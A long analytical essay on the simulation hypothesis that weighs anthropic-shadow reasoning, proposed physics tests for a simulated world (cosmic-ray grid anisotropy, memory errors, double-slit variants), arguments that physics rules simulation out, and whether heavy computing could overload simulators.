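An obvious objection is that we could only have observed survival, because nobody would be here if the simulators had ended the world. Max Tegmark and Bostrom made a similar argument about natural disasters in 2005. The long survival of life on Earth does not show that such disasters are rare, they argued, because observers will always find that their own species has survived, however often disasters sterilize planets. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom later called the histories that nobody could live to observe an "anthropic shadow", and claimed that it leads us to underestimate the risk of extinction.

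In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the anthropic shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. On his view, what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and whether we could easily have had different evidence does not matter in itself. In his example, a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Normally she learns nothing from this about smaller fish. But if she knows that somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small ones. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that alone does not determine what she should conclude.

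He makes a similar comparison with people who live to 100 on a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher goes looking for centenarians on the diet, their survival is weak evidence that it works, because the researcher would probably have found some even if it didn't. If the researcher instead picks ten people on the diet at random when they are young, and all of them reach 100, the diet looks very good.

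Thomas then considers supervolcanoes, each of which has some chance of ending all life. He grants that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate implies. But life's long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he calculates that the two effects cancel. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly concludes that the straightforward way of estimating catastrophic risks is probably fine, although its author worries about having missed something.

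Physicists who test whether the world is simulated face a simpler problem than people wondering about ancient volcanoes. They are alive before the test, like the young people the researcher picks at random, so they do not have to decide what to infer from having been born at all. Greene's comparison with Russian roulette depends on the same kind of inference, because someone who pulls the trigger and hears a click has learned something about the gun, even though she would not have been alive to learn anything if it had fired.

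The plain update is therefore correct, but it isn't enough to estimate the risk. We would have survived whether the simulators ignored a test or rewound the world and changed the result. Besides, Greene's warning concerns positive results, and we have no record of any. We have survived some negative results, but he never thought those were dangerous.

Even a few positive results would not be enough. Suppose that we began with no idea of the chance that simulators would end a world after a discovery and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After surviving n discoveries, we should put the chance that the next one would end the world at

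1 / (n + 2)

To bring the estimated risk down to one in a million, we would have to survive about a million discoveries that we are simulated. A civilization can hardly make that discovery so many times, and after the first it would have little reason to keep checking.

Turchin and colleagues also try to estimate how long a simulation will last without knowing what its makers want. They treat the present as a random moment in the simulation's run, which suggests that about half of the run remains. This is a version of the Doomsday Argument, which uses our place in history to predict how soon history will end. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, argues that the Doomsday Argument fails once we reason properly about chances. Even if it worked, it would estimate the total risk from all causes, but the laboratory needs to know how much a test would add.

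They also try to learn from experience by taking some 20 years of open discussion of the simulation hypothesis as evidence that the simulators tolerate it. They call this evidence weak because of the selection effect, but if Thomas is right, it is stronger than they claim. They are also inconsistent, because they don't allow for the selection effect elsewhere in the paper. There they argue that we are probably not at the bottom of a very long chain of nested simulations, since some world above us would then be shutting down now, and our world evidently is not.

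How much we learn from surviving 20 years of such discussion depends on the rate of endings we are trying to rule out. Suppose we began by thinking it equally likely that simulators end 10 per cent of worlds for each year of discussion or that they end none. Surviving 20 years should lower our credence in the first hypothesis from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. If the suspected rate were 1 per cent a year, our credence would fall only to 45 per cent. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against simulators who are quick to punish speculation, but hardly any evidence against patient ones. It also doesn't help us choose between Greene and his critics, since all of them expected philosophical discussion to be harmless.

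## Whether physics could show that the world is simulated

Learning that we are simulated is a danger only if some experiment can reveal it. In 2012, Martin Savage and his colleagues proposed a cosmic-ray test in enough detail to show what such an experiment would require.

### Looking for a grid

Physicists already simulate tiny regions of the universe. The strong force binds quarks into protons and neutrons, and its equations are usually too hard to solve exactly. Physicists therefore replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and use a computer to calculate the fields at each point. The simulated regions are a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10^-15 metres, roughly the radius of a proton), and neighbouring points are about a tenth of a femtometre apart.

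In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), Beane, Davoudi and Savage supposed that future scientists would extend this method to cells, people and eventually a whole universe. They then asked what we would notice if we lived in such a simulation. They assumed that its grid was cubic and rigid, and that the simulators represented matter on it in the simplest way, without the corrections that physicists now routinely add. They made the second assumption because early simulations tend to use whatever takes the least computation. However, they admitted that probably only the very earliest simulations of a universe would be so crude.

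A cubic grid has preferred directions, since moving along an edge of a cube differs from moving along its diagonal. For a particle with little momentum the difference is negligible, because its quantum wavelength stretches over a great many grid points. As the momentum rises, the wavelength shrinks towards the grid spacing, and the particle's energy starts to depend on which way it is going. For a boson, the class of particle that includes the photon, Beane and colleagues give the relation

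sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2) + (bm/2)²

Here b is the grid spacing, E the energy, m the mass, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ the momentum along the three axes, in units that set the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant to 1. When b is very small, the formula becomes Einstein's E² = k² + m², which has no preferred direction. Because a sine cannot exceed 1, the grid also imposes a maximum energy. For a massless particle, this maximum is about 1.76/b along an axis and 2.63/b along the long diagonal of a cube.

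To test for a grid, physicists therefore need the most energetic particles they can find, which are cosmic rays. Ordinary physics also predicts a limit on their energy, called the GZK cutoff after Greisen, Zatsepin and Kuzmin. Above a certain energy, protons collide with the cosmic background radiation and lose energy on the way to us. Beane and colleagues put the cutoff at about 6 × 10^20 electronvolts and noted that the observed number of cosmic rays falls off near that energy. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a survey of possible signs of advanced technology, puts it at about 5 × 10^19 electronvolts. The two figures differ by roughly a factor of ten, which is tolerable for such a rough estimate.

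If particles reach about 10^11 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts), the grid must allow them to. That gives the bound

1/b ≳ 10^11 GeV, or b ≲ 10^-12 femtometres = 10^-27 metres

The Planck energy, at which physicists expect gravity to show strong quantum effects, is about 10^19 GeV, or 100 million times higher than the bound. The spacing of a grid could therefore be far larger than the Planck length of about 10^-35 metres and still satisfy the bound.

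The bound limits how coarse a grid could be, but it is not evidence that there is one. Physicists would need to find a pattern in the directions from which the most energetic cosmic rays arrive. If the grid itself causes the cutoff, the pattern should have the symmetry of a cube, so that it looks the same after a quarter turn around any of three perpendicular axes. Vidal and colleagues say the sign would be a statistically significant variation in the cutoff energy across the sky, and they report no detection. Unevenness alone would not be enough, because the sources of cosmic rays may be unevenly spread and magnetic fields bend the particles' paths. A nearby source could explain one bright patch much more easily than a pattern that repeated along three perpendicular axes.

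If the grid is much finer than the bound requires, protons lose their energy in collisions before the grid's effects become visible. The directional effect that Beane and colleagues calculated shrinks with the square of the spacing, so a grid ten times finer makes it a hundred times weaker. If the spacing were the Planck length, the effect on even the most energetic cosmic rays would be around one part in 10^16. But simulators have a reason to prefer a coarse grid, because halving the spacing in today's calculations multiplies the computation by about 64.

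The assumption of a rigid grid matters more here than the assumption of a crude method, because the maximum energy comes from the grid itself and would remain if the simulators used a better method. Beane and colleagues expect our own descendants to use meshes that adapt to whatever they are simulating, and simulators who refined the mesh around every fast particle might leave no pattern at all. Beane and colleagues also argue that simulators with finite resources must use some spacing greater than zero, so discovery is always possible in principle. In practice, the spacing could be far too small for any detector to reveal.

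### Errors in computer memory

The memory test mentioned earlier comes from Samuel Alexander (not the blogger Scott Alexander). In *A type of simulation which some experimental evidence suggests we don't live in*, Alexander (2018) pointed out that if a computer runs our world, particles in the simulators' world might flip bits in its memory, just as cosmic rays cause "soft errors" in our computers. If each bit in our computers corresponds to one bit in theirs, an error in their bit would appear as an error in ours. Putting our computer in a vault would not prevent these errors, because a simulated vault would not shield the simulators' hardware.

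To test this, he used results that engineers had published in an IBM journal in 1996, from a study of how cosmic rays affect memory chips. The engineers ran 864 memory modules for 4,671 hours on the second floor of a building and found 24 soft errors. They then ran the same modules for 5,863 hours in a vault under about 20 metres of rock and found none.

If the rock had made no difference, the engineers should have found about 30 errors in the vault. But the result does not rule out a low rate of errors from outside the world. If such errors arrived at a tenth of the error rate measured on the second floor, the engineers would have expected three in the vault and had about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none.

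Even a perfect null result would rule out very little. Alexander's argument requires that the simulators' memory be prone to errors and that they use one bit to store each of ours. Our engineers protect important computers by storing extra bits that let the machine detect and correct errors, and simulators could presumably do the same. Alexander says that he excludes only a very specific type of simulation, but he considers it progress that any natural version of the hypothesis makes a prediction that could turn out false.

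A positive result would have been hard to interpret. The materials in early memory chips were slightly radioactive and flipped bits from inside the computer, so engineers would first have suspected the chips if errors persisted underground. Alexander accepts that persistent errors might come from an ordinary source that nobody had controlled for. To make the outside explanation convincing, physicists would have to keep removing ordinary sources and still find errors.

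The papers on this test and the cosmic-ray test only reinterpret measurements that other people had made for other reasons, though Turchin and colleagues count both tests as already done.

### Experiments with single photons

In *On testing the simulation theory*, Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) consider the idea that a simulation fills in detail only on demand, as a video game does for its players. They suggest that such a simulation determines the result of a measurement when the information becomes available to an observer, rather than when an instrument detects something. They propose to test this with variations on the double-slit experiment.

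In that experiment, physicists send photons one at a time towards a barrier with two slits. Each photon makes a single dot on a screen behind the barrier, but the dots from many photons form stripes, as if each photon had passed through both slits as a wave. If the apparatus registers which slit each photon went through, the stripes disappear.

The simplest proposal is to leave the detectors at the slits switched on but unplug the cables to the recording device. If the stripes came back, this would support the idea that the world is computed for observers. Standard quantum theory predicts no stripes, because each photon has already left a trace in the detector, whether or not anybody can read it. Experiments from the 1990s support the standard prediction. *Quantum mechanics needs no consciousness (and the other way around)* (2010) describes how the stripes disappeared in these experiments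 even though only a single atom or photon carried the information about the path and no observer had access to it.

Another proposal uses pairs of USB drives. For each run, one drive stores the positions of the dots and the other stores which slit each photon used. Before anyone looks at the data, the experimenters choose half of the slit-data drives at random and destroy them beyond recovery. The test succeeds if the dot positions form stripes only in the runs whose slit data were destroyed. Standard theory predicts no stripes in any run, so a repeatable success would contradict it.

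The remaining proposals use entangled pairs of photons, in which the second photon carries information about which slit the first one used. After the first has hit the screen, the second either reaches a detector that reveals the slit or passes through optics that erase the information. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a computer could predict which will happen from where the first photon landed. By their formula, the chance that the slit information survives would be about one third if the photon landed in the middle of a bright stripe and nearly 1 if it landed in a dark gap.

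But in standard theory the dots show stripes only after experimenters sort them by which detector the second photon reached. Two detectors receive the photons whose slit information was erased, and the stripes for one fill the gaps between the stripes for the other. The combined dots show no stripes, so the position of the first dot gives no clue and the chance stays at one half.

The paper's most ambitious proposal is meant to force the simulation into a contradiction. A person sees where the first photon lands and then decides whether to record or erase the slit information carried by the second. The paper suggests a delay of about 60 seconds between the two events. A photon in empty space would travel 18 million kilometres in that time, so the paper also discusses having a microprocessor make the decision much faster.

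The person follows a rule designed to produce a contradiction. Suppose part of the screen receives 70 per cent of the dots in a striped pattern but 50 per cent in a plain one. When a dot lands there, she records the photon's slit, which should make the pattern plain. When a dot lands elsewhere, she erases that information, which should make the pattern striped. If the pattern really depended on her later choice, 50 per cent of the photons would land inside the area and 30 per cent outside it. The other 20 per cent would have to land nowhere, which is impossible.

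The paper concludes that something strange must happen. If the pattern is always plain, the authors would take this as a strong sign that the world is simulated. If it is always striped, they would call it a paradox, and if it is neither, a discontinuity. They describe the experiment as likely to succeed because they count all these outcomes as successes. Yet standard theory predicts that the unsorted dots form a plain pattern whatever anyone does to the second photons. An unsimulated world would therefore produce the result they regard as a strong sign of simulation.

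Campbell and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had performed this last experiment. In August 2024, the PRLog press release *New quantum experiments to test simulation hypothesis and its connection to consciousness* announced that two teams were carrying out the first of five planned experiments. One team was at California State Polytechnic University in Pomona and the other at a Canadian university that chose to remain anonymous. IFLScience's *Controversial physicists say they are about to test whether we're living in a simulation* added that the project had raised money on Kickstarter and that it was not clear which experiment the teams had chosen.

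Campbell says in the press release that his hypothesis differs from Bostrom's because he thinks consciousness is fundamental and not a product of the simulation. If he is right, the players' minds, like those of the people in *The Matrix*, might survive a shutdown of the computer. He also gives no reason to think the computer is running a historical study, so a positive result would not by itself support Greene's reason for expecting termination.

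### Watching and provoking

Some of these tests only record what happens anyway, while others create conditions that might never have arisen otherwise. If our world runs on a rigid grid, a cosmic ray crosses it the same way whether or not a detector is in its path. The cosmic-ray test changes only what people know, so if it endangers a simulated world, it does so by revealing that the world is simulated. The memory test involved even less interference, because the engineers had finished with the chips more than 20 years before Alexander wrote about them. If he had found evidence of errors from outside, the simulators' machine would have been making those errors all along.

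The cosmic-ray test is difficult to prohibit because observatories already record the energies and directions of cosmic rays to learn where they come from. A ban would have to forbid people from looking for a particular pattern in existing data, and anybody with a copy of the data could break it.

If the simulation fills in detail only on demand, no observation is entirely passive, because each one makes the computer do a little more work. But people make observations all the time, so a test is unusual only if it requires something of the computer that other observations don't.

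Particle colliders look like a clear case of provoking, but nature already produces more violent collisions. When a cosmic-ray proton with an energy of 10^11 GeV hits a proton at rest, the energy available in the collision is about

√(2 × 0.94 × 10^11) ≈ 430,000 GeV

This energy is about 30 times what the Large Hadron Collider produces when two protons collide. A simulation that calculates events everywhere and would fail at the collider's energies should already have failed in the upper atmosphere.

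The contradictory photon experiment is a better example of provocation, since nature is unlikely to contain anything that chooses what to erase based on where a photon has just landed. The experiment is meant to create a situation the simulation's program cannot handle, so it could cause a fault as well as reveal that the world is simulated. However, if the pattern is always plain, as standard theory predicts, the program has no contradiction to resolve. The photons add almost nothing to the computer's workload. Experiments that build large quantum systems could overload the computer if the simulators use an ordinary one.

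The simulators might also have arranged for us to discover that our world is simulated. Hsu and Zee suggested in 2006 that whoever made our universe could have left a message in the cosmic background radiation. Vidal and colleagues note that Hippke rebutted this idea in 2020. If such a message exists, the simulators presumably meant it to be read, so reading it would be one of the safer ways to find out.

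### Claims that physics rules a simulation out

If physics could prove that no computer runs our world, people could do these tests without worrying about simulators. Vidal and colleagues mention a 2017 result that might seem to be evidence that our world isn't simulated. Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that simulating a phenomenon related to the quantum Hall effect would be exponentially difficult. The quantum Hall effect occurs when electrons in a very thin layer are cooled and placed in a strong magnetic field.

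Quantum systems are difficult to simulate in general because a complete description of one can require so many numbers. An ordinary computer may need 2^300 numbers to describe 300 particles, even when each has only two possible states. That is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around 10^80. This alone does not prove that no computer could simulate our world.

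But that conclusion does not follow, because the difficulty concerns classical computers. The simulators could use a quantum computer, whose parts can take on states of this kind, or they could live in a world with far more matter than ours. Their computer could also be slow, because people inside the simulation cannot tell how long it takes to produce each second of their time. At most, the result makes it less likely that a classical computer in a world like ours is calculating everything in full.

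Conversely, Vidal and colleagues suggest that if states that are too hard to compute never occurred in nature, this might be a sign that a computer with limited power runs the world. For example, physicists might find that quantum computers always stop working above a certain size. They would first suspect noise, and then some unknown physical law. To rule these out, they would have to build larger and larger machines, which might overload a classical simulator.

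Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, arguing that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible. They describe a future theory of quantum gravity as a set of axioms with mechanical rules for drawing conclusions. If the axioms are consistent and can express arithmetic, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements can never be proved using those rules. They derive similar limits from theorems by Tarski and Chaitin. They conclude that a complete account of nature needs a source of truth that no algorithm can reproduce. They say our universe therefore cannot be a simulation, since any simulation would run on an algorithm. A Castanet news report, *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation*, presented this argument as a mathematical proof.

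The argument is weakest where it moves from what a theory can prove to what a computer can run. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment written as a personal project, illustrates the difference with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. No algorithm can determine, for every possible starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Yet a computer can run any of these patterns step by step, because calculating the next step does not require predicting how the pattern will end.

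Redden argues that to rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that nature solves an undecidable problem in getting from one moment to the next. Nobody has evidence of any physical process that does this. Faizal and colleagues do cite real undecidable problems in physics, such as whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy and the next one. No algorithm can answer this for every material, but that doesn't prevent a computer from calculating what one finite sample does over the next second. Their argument also assumes that the non-algorithmic source of truth exists in nature. If it does, an algorithm could not reproduce the whole of nature, but Gödel's theorem gives us no reason to think it does.

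### Imitating what people observe

These arguments also assume that simulators must reproduce the whole universe. Turchin and colleagues define a simulation as something that provides the same observations as a world while using fewer computations than its inhabitants would expect. They point out that most people have seen many nuclear explosions, but only on film. A film shows the flash and the cloud without anyone calculating what happens to a single uranium atom.

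Similarly, simulators do not need to calculate the state of every electron in a quantum Hall experiment. The electrical resistance in such experiments settles at values given by a simple formula, so the simulators could insert the correct value when a physicist reads the meter. Faking the result would be harder if the physicist used a large quantum computer to factor a number. She could check the answer by multiplying the factors, so the simulators would have to find the right ones.

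Even if Faizal and colleagues were right about the universe as a whole, their argument would not apply to a simulation that only imitates observations. Humanity has made a finite number of measurements, each to a finite number of digits, and a computer can print any finite list of numbers. No finite record could therefore meet Greene's condition for ruling out a simulation, although some records might take so much computation to produce that a simulation would seem unlikely.

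### What a strange result would be worth

A positive result has a different problem, because an unsimulated world might also produce it. In 2012, measurements of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, differed from theory by about 3.6 standard deviations. Beane and colleagues calculated that a crude grid could account for the difference if 1/b were about 3.6 × 10^7 GeV. Cosmic rays rule out this explanation, because a grid that coarse would limit them to roughly a three-thousandth of the energies they reach. Beane and colleagues also note that more conventional new physics could produce such a deviation.

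They consider a cubic pattern in cosmic rays much better evidence, though they add that a grid isn't the only thing that could break the symmetry between directions. A field that fills space and points one way would also break it. Even a grid might be natural. Some physicists have proposed that the universe is a kind of computer with nobody outside it. One reason most physicists have shown little interest in natural grids is that a grid should also disturb physics at low energies, unless many constants are finely adjusted to hide the effect. Beane and colleagues argue that a simulation built like today's calculations would avoid this problem. If so, a grid visible only at the highest energies would favor the simulation hypothesis until somebody found a natural grid with the same property.

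We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that your credence in the simulation hypothesis is one third and that a simulated world has one chance in a thousand of showing a cubic pattern. If an unsimulated world has one chance in 10,000 of showing the same pattern, through a natural grid or a mistake, then finding it should raise your credence to

(1/3 × 1/1,000) / (1/3 × 1/1,000 + 2/3 × 1/10,000) = 5/6

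If the pattern is equally likely in simulated and unsimulated worlds, seeing it should leave your credence that the world is simulated at one third. For your credence to rise above 99 per cent, the chance of the pattern appearing in an unsimulated world would have to be below about one in 200,000. Repeating the measurement at other observatories can reduce the chance of a mistake to that level, but it doesn't change how likely an unsimulated world is to have a natural grid.

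Theorists could work on this part of the problem without building a detector. They would need to find out whether an unsimulated universe could have a grid that shows only in the most energetic cosmic rays, and whether a simulation of our physics has to leave such a pattern. If they could show that an unsimulated universe almost certainly could not have such a grid, finding a cubic pattern would be close to decisive. Beane and colleagues note that nobody has yet put gravity or the weak nuclear force on a grid. If every workable method needs a rigid grid with a spacing near 10^-27 metres, failing to find the pattern would be strong evidence against any simulation that calculates physics everywhere, but it would mean very little if someone finds a method that needs no fixed grid. By Greene's reasoning, this research should be as safe as philosophical argument.

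Neither answer would cover simulators who only imitate observations. For a negative result to rule them out, physicists would have to show that nobody outside the world could correct an instrument's reading or the memory of it, but they would have to rely on instruments and memories to show this.

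## Whether heavy computation would burden the simulators

Simulators who can alter an instrument's reading can hide whatever a cosmic-ray detector would have found. A computer gives them more trouble, because people check its answers, and a wrong answer may contradict something they can work out themselves. How much trouble depends on how the simulation handles things nobody is observing.

### Full detail or detail on demand

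The simulators' program might update every particle in the world at every step, with no shortcuts for matter in which little is happening. It would then do as much computation for a kilogram of silicon lying on a beach as for a kilogram running calculations in a processor. A new data center would take no more computation to simulate than its raw materials did in the ground. This would be true even if the data center ran ancestor simulations. The program would update the electrons in the same way whether or not their pattern represented people, so the unbounded nesting that worries Greene could not overload it.

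Heavy computation is a hazard only in a simulation that fills in detail on demand. Such a program can store the beach as little more than a shape, a color and a texture. If people turn the sand into processors and use them, the program may have to follow every logic element, as Bostrom supposed. The inhabitants' choices can therefore increase the computing power needed to run their world.

### Answers that simulators cannot fake

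Even an on-demand simulation could fake a lot of computing while doing little itself. Suppose a team calculates the trillionth digit of pi. The simulators could make up a digit, store it, and supply it again if a second team repeated the calculation with a different formula. The digit would probably be wrong, but people could discover this only through another enormous calculation on machines that the simulators also control.

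Bitcoin is harder to fake. The computers that maintain this digital currency use a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. In each round, they compete to find an input whose hash falls below a set target. The best known method is to try one input after another, which takes an enormous number of attempts. Checking an answer is easy. A phone can do it at once, and a patient person could do it with pencil and paper. To pass off a false answer, the simulators would have to tamper with every such check. Finding an input that works would be simpler, but unless the simulators know a shortcut, they would need about as many attempts as the simulated computers appear to make.

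Code-breaking need not take the simulators much computation, even though a code-breaker may try a vast number of keys and can confirm the right one by reading the message. The sender has the key, so the simulators can copy it from her computer. They only have to recognize what the code-breaker is looking for and supply it at a plausible moment. The same method works for passwords, and for factoring large numbers that somebody made by multiplying two secret primes. Puzzles take the simulators a lot of computation when nobody in the world has the answer yet but anybody could check it.

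Quantum computers would make some of these puzzles require much more computation from simulators with only ordinary computers, because large quantum systems are hard to simulate on them. The simulators can fake output that ordinary computers can hardly check, but not the factors of a large number that nobody built from known primes. Cryptographers commonly rate the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number on ordinary computers at about 2^112 steps, or 5 × 10^33. That is far too many for our computers, but a planet-sized computer that performed 10^42 steps a second would need about five nanoseconds. Simulators with their own quantum computers could factor the number about as easily as the people inside the simulation.

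### The sizes involved

Bostrom's estimate for simulating human history assumes 100 billion people living 50 years each, with brains that perform between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. The lower figure comes from scaling up the computation needed to reproduce the function of a piece of the retina, which engineers have done, and the higher one from the number of synapses and how often they fire. He left out the computation needed to supply people's senses, which take in only about 10^8 bits a second. Multiplying his figures gives about 10^34 to 10^37 operations, ten times the range he printed, but he said an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much. At 10^42 operations a second, the planet-sized computer would still finish in about 15 millionths of a second at most.

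Human computing is tiny compared with the planet-sized computer. Turchin and colleagues put the Bitcoin network at about 10^23 "flops", or floating-point operations per second, in 2019. That figure is at best a rough conversion, because floating-point operations are arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, while hashing uses only whole numbers and rearranged bits. Taken at face value, it makes the planet-sized computer 10^19 times as fast as the network. Bostrom also cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions a second, so a hundred of them could match the network. People have built many more computers since 2019, but even if all the world's computers together did a million times as much work as that network, the planet-sized computer would be ten trillion times as fast.

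Computers look like a larger burden when compared with brains. On Bostrom's figures, the brains of eight billion people perform between 8 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^26 operations a second. A single network in 2019 would have increased the computation needed to simulate everyone alive by between one eight-thousandth and one eighth. Bostrom noted that as people build more and faster computers, simulating the machines might eventually take more computation than simulating the brains.

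Extra computation matters if the simulators have no capacity to spare. A planet-sized computer could run about 10^15 worlds like ours at normal speed, even on the higher estimate of the computation brains require, and simulators might fill it. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* argues that even an advanced civilization will want to use its resources as productively as possible. If every world then needed an eighth more computation, a full machine of any size would be overloaded.

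Turchin and colleagues rank overload first among the causes of termination. They use Bitcoin as an example because a simulator could not easily approximate it. They say that overload follows inevitably from the setup of the simulation argument. That may be true of simulations that multiply without limit, but it is much less convincing for Bitcoin, because an ordinary network has a definite size that simulators could plan for.

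Greene worries less about ordinary computation than about nested simulation. Simulators studying their own past would know roughly how many computers their ancestors built, and could set aside enough capacity. They would also have a strong reason to do so. A discovery about cosmic rays might spoil one run in a million, which researchers could throw away. But if ordinary computing overloaded the machine, it would do so in nearly every run at about the same date, and ending those runs would leave the researchers with no data on any later period.

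The simulators would find it harder to predict how much computing power they needed if the simulated history departed from their own. If they changed the outcome of a war, for example, the survivors might build a thousand times as many computers as expected, and the simulators would have to decide how to handle the extra computation.

### What simulators could do instead

The simulators' mildest response to a heavy computation would be to slow the program down. If each simulated second takes ten seconds to compute, the clocks, brains and processors inside all slow down together, and nobody there has an outside clock to compare them with. On Bostrom's figures, simulating all of human history would take only about 15 seconds, even if computers inside the world multiplied the total work by a million.

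Slowing the simulation would be a nuisance if it were run for entertainment, because customers who had joined the world from outside would notice the delay. It also wouldn't fix a shortage of memory. Greene quotes the journalist John Tierney, who imagined a world ending with the message "Insufficient Memory to Continue Simulation". Bostrom thinks memory is no tighter a limit than speed, and the simulators could presumably move some of the data to slower storage.

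The simulators could also save computation by skipping parts of people's lives and giving them false memories of the missing time, as Bostrom mentions. Skipping a third of everyone's experience would free enough capacity for more than two Bitcoin networks of the 2019 size, even on the lowest estimate for brains. But Turchin and colleagues point out that shortcuts in the physics could have visible effects, which the simulators would then have to correct in what people observe. If they cut too much detail to avoid an overload, they might reveal that the world is simulated.

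The simulators could limit ordinary computing without rewriting the laws of physics or human psychology. A fire in a chip factory or a collapse in the price of Bitcoin would reduce the load, and events like these already happen. If the simulators did not want to interfere with history, they could add hardware instead.

The simulators might still not choose a mild response. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* observes that an operator might prefer to use the machine for a different simulation, and a world that needs more computation than expected would be an obvious one to drop. But overload leaves the simulators with more options than a discovery does. They can slow the program without changing anyone's history, while making people forget a discovery would require altering the world.

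### Outgrowing a planetarium

People could also increase the computation an on-demand world needs by traveling. In 2001 the writer Stephen Baxter proposed the planetarium hypothesis, which holds that we see no other civilizations because somebody has surrounded us with a faked environment. An expanding civilization could outgrow such an environment. A star seen from Earth only has to be a point of light with the right spectrum, but settlers who arrive there need planets to walk on and rocks to analyze, and what they find has to agree with what astronomers on Earth recorded.

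Turchin and colleagues mention Whitworth's related suggestion that the limits of the simulators' computer best explain some physical laws, such as the speed-of-light limit. A speed limit would help the simulators. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship would take more than 40 years to reach the nearest star, so the simulators would have decades to prepare the star's planets or stop the ship with an accident. They might have much less warning of a new computing network.

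### How much energy a simulation would need

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that simulators living in a universe like ours could not run our world. He starts from the holographic principle, which limits the information in a region of space according to its surface area. He then applies the thermodynamic rule that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. For T he uses the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. From these he calculates the minimum energy needed to set up each of three simulations.

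| What the simulation covers | Information (bits) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 |
| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10^74 | about 3 × 10^52 |
| The Earth in low detail | 1.7 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 |

The first needs about 3 × 10^30 times the energy in the visible universe. The second needs roughly half of what the simulators would get by converting a cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy, and about that much again for every step of the program.

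Simulating the low-detail Earth would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. Vazza bases the level of detail on neutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole planet and that detectors have recorded at energies of about 10^17 electronvolts. He infers that the simulation must resolve distances of about 10^-23 meters everywhere inside the Earth and advance in steps of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds. He assumes that the simulators compute with a tiny black hole, which on current theory is the fastest possible computer for its mass. Even that computer would need between 4.2 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^15 seconds to simulate one second. The longer time is about 100 million years. The shorter is about 1.3 million years, not the 14 million that Vazza gives.

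The people inside would not notice the delay, so it does not let them rule out a simulation. But the simulation would be useless for research, because even at the faster speed, simulating a century would take about 300,000 times the present age of the universe.

Vazza's result and Bostrom's differ so much because they describe different designs. Vazza's low-detail Earth requires about 4 × 10^82 operations for each simulated second, while Bostrom thought that 10^36 would cover all of human history. Bostrom's simulators, who do not follow neutrinos through the planet, could wait until a detector at the South Pole was due to record one and then write a plausible flash of light into its data. Vazza concedes in a footnote that simulators could invent data for astronomers with modest computing power, and the same method should work for neutrino physicists.

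Vazza replies to this in the journal version of his paper, *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. He accepts that physics cannot rule out a simulation of one person's experiences, but claims that a consistent world shared by many people soon requires a detailed model of the planet. This is plausible where many experiments bear on the same piece of matter, but less so for the Earth's interior, where the best seismic measurements, according to Vazza, have a resolution of only about 100 kilometers. A preprint replying to him, *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View*, claims that a simulation driven by events and observers would need far less computing power.

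Other critics object that the simulators' universe may have different physics. *Vazza overstates constraints on simulation* (2025) points out that Vazza knows nothing about physics unlike our own. Edge and Brown (2026) replied to him in a commentary in the same journal. In their newsletter article, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept that a universe like ours cannot simulate a similar one but deny that Bostrom assumed the simulators' universe is like ours. Bostrom had indeed written that the physics of the simulators' world may or may not resemble ours.

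Vazza largely agrees. He generated a million imaginary universes, varying six physical constants by many orders of magnitude. After adjusting for each universe's own scale, he found that simulators in some of them could run the low-detail Earth in real time on roughly the power of a nuclear reactor. He also admits that the laws of physics themselves might be different. He compares us to conscious characters in *Pac-Man*, who would measure energy in "Power Pellets" and could never work out that our world has gravity.

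Greene cannot avoid the problem this way, however, because the simulators in his argument are studying their own past, so their physics must be the same as ours. If Vazza is right, they cannot simulate even one planet in full detail and would have to compute details only when they are needed. Vazza's calculation therefore counts against simulators like Greene's only if they want full detail. If they don't, it implies that they use the one design in which heavy computation could be dangerous. Simulators in a universe whose physics allows more computation might be able to simulate everything in full detail, and then our computers would not burden them at all.

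### What the inhabitants could find out

To judge the danger, people would need to know which design the simulators use, how much capacity they have set aside, and what they do when it runs out. The design is hard to test because the two designs differ only in what happens when nobody is observing, and any test requires observation.

Turchin and colleagues stress that people inside a simulation cannot know what resources its makers have, or whether a number that seems enormous to us is trivial to them. The Bitcoin network has run for years without any obvious ill effect, which is what we would expect in base reality, in a full-detail simulation, or in an on-demand one with capacity to spare. We would also expect this if the simulators had been slowing the program down since the network started.

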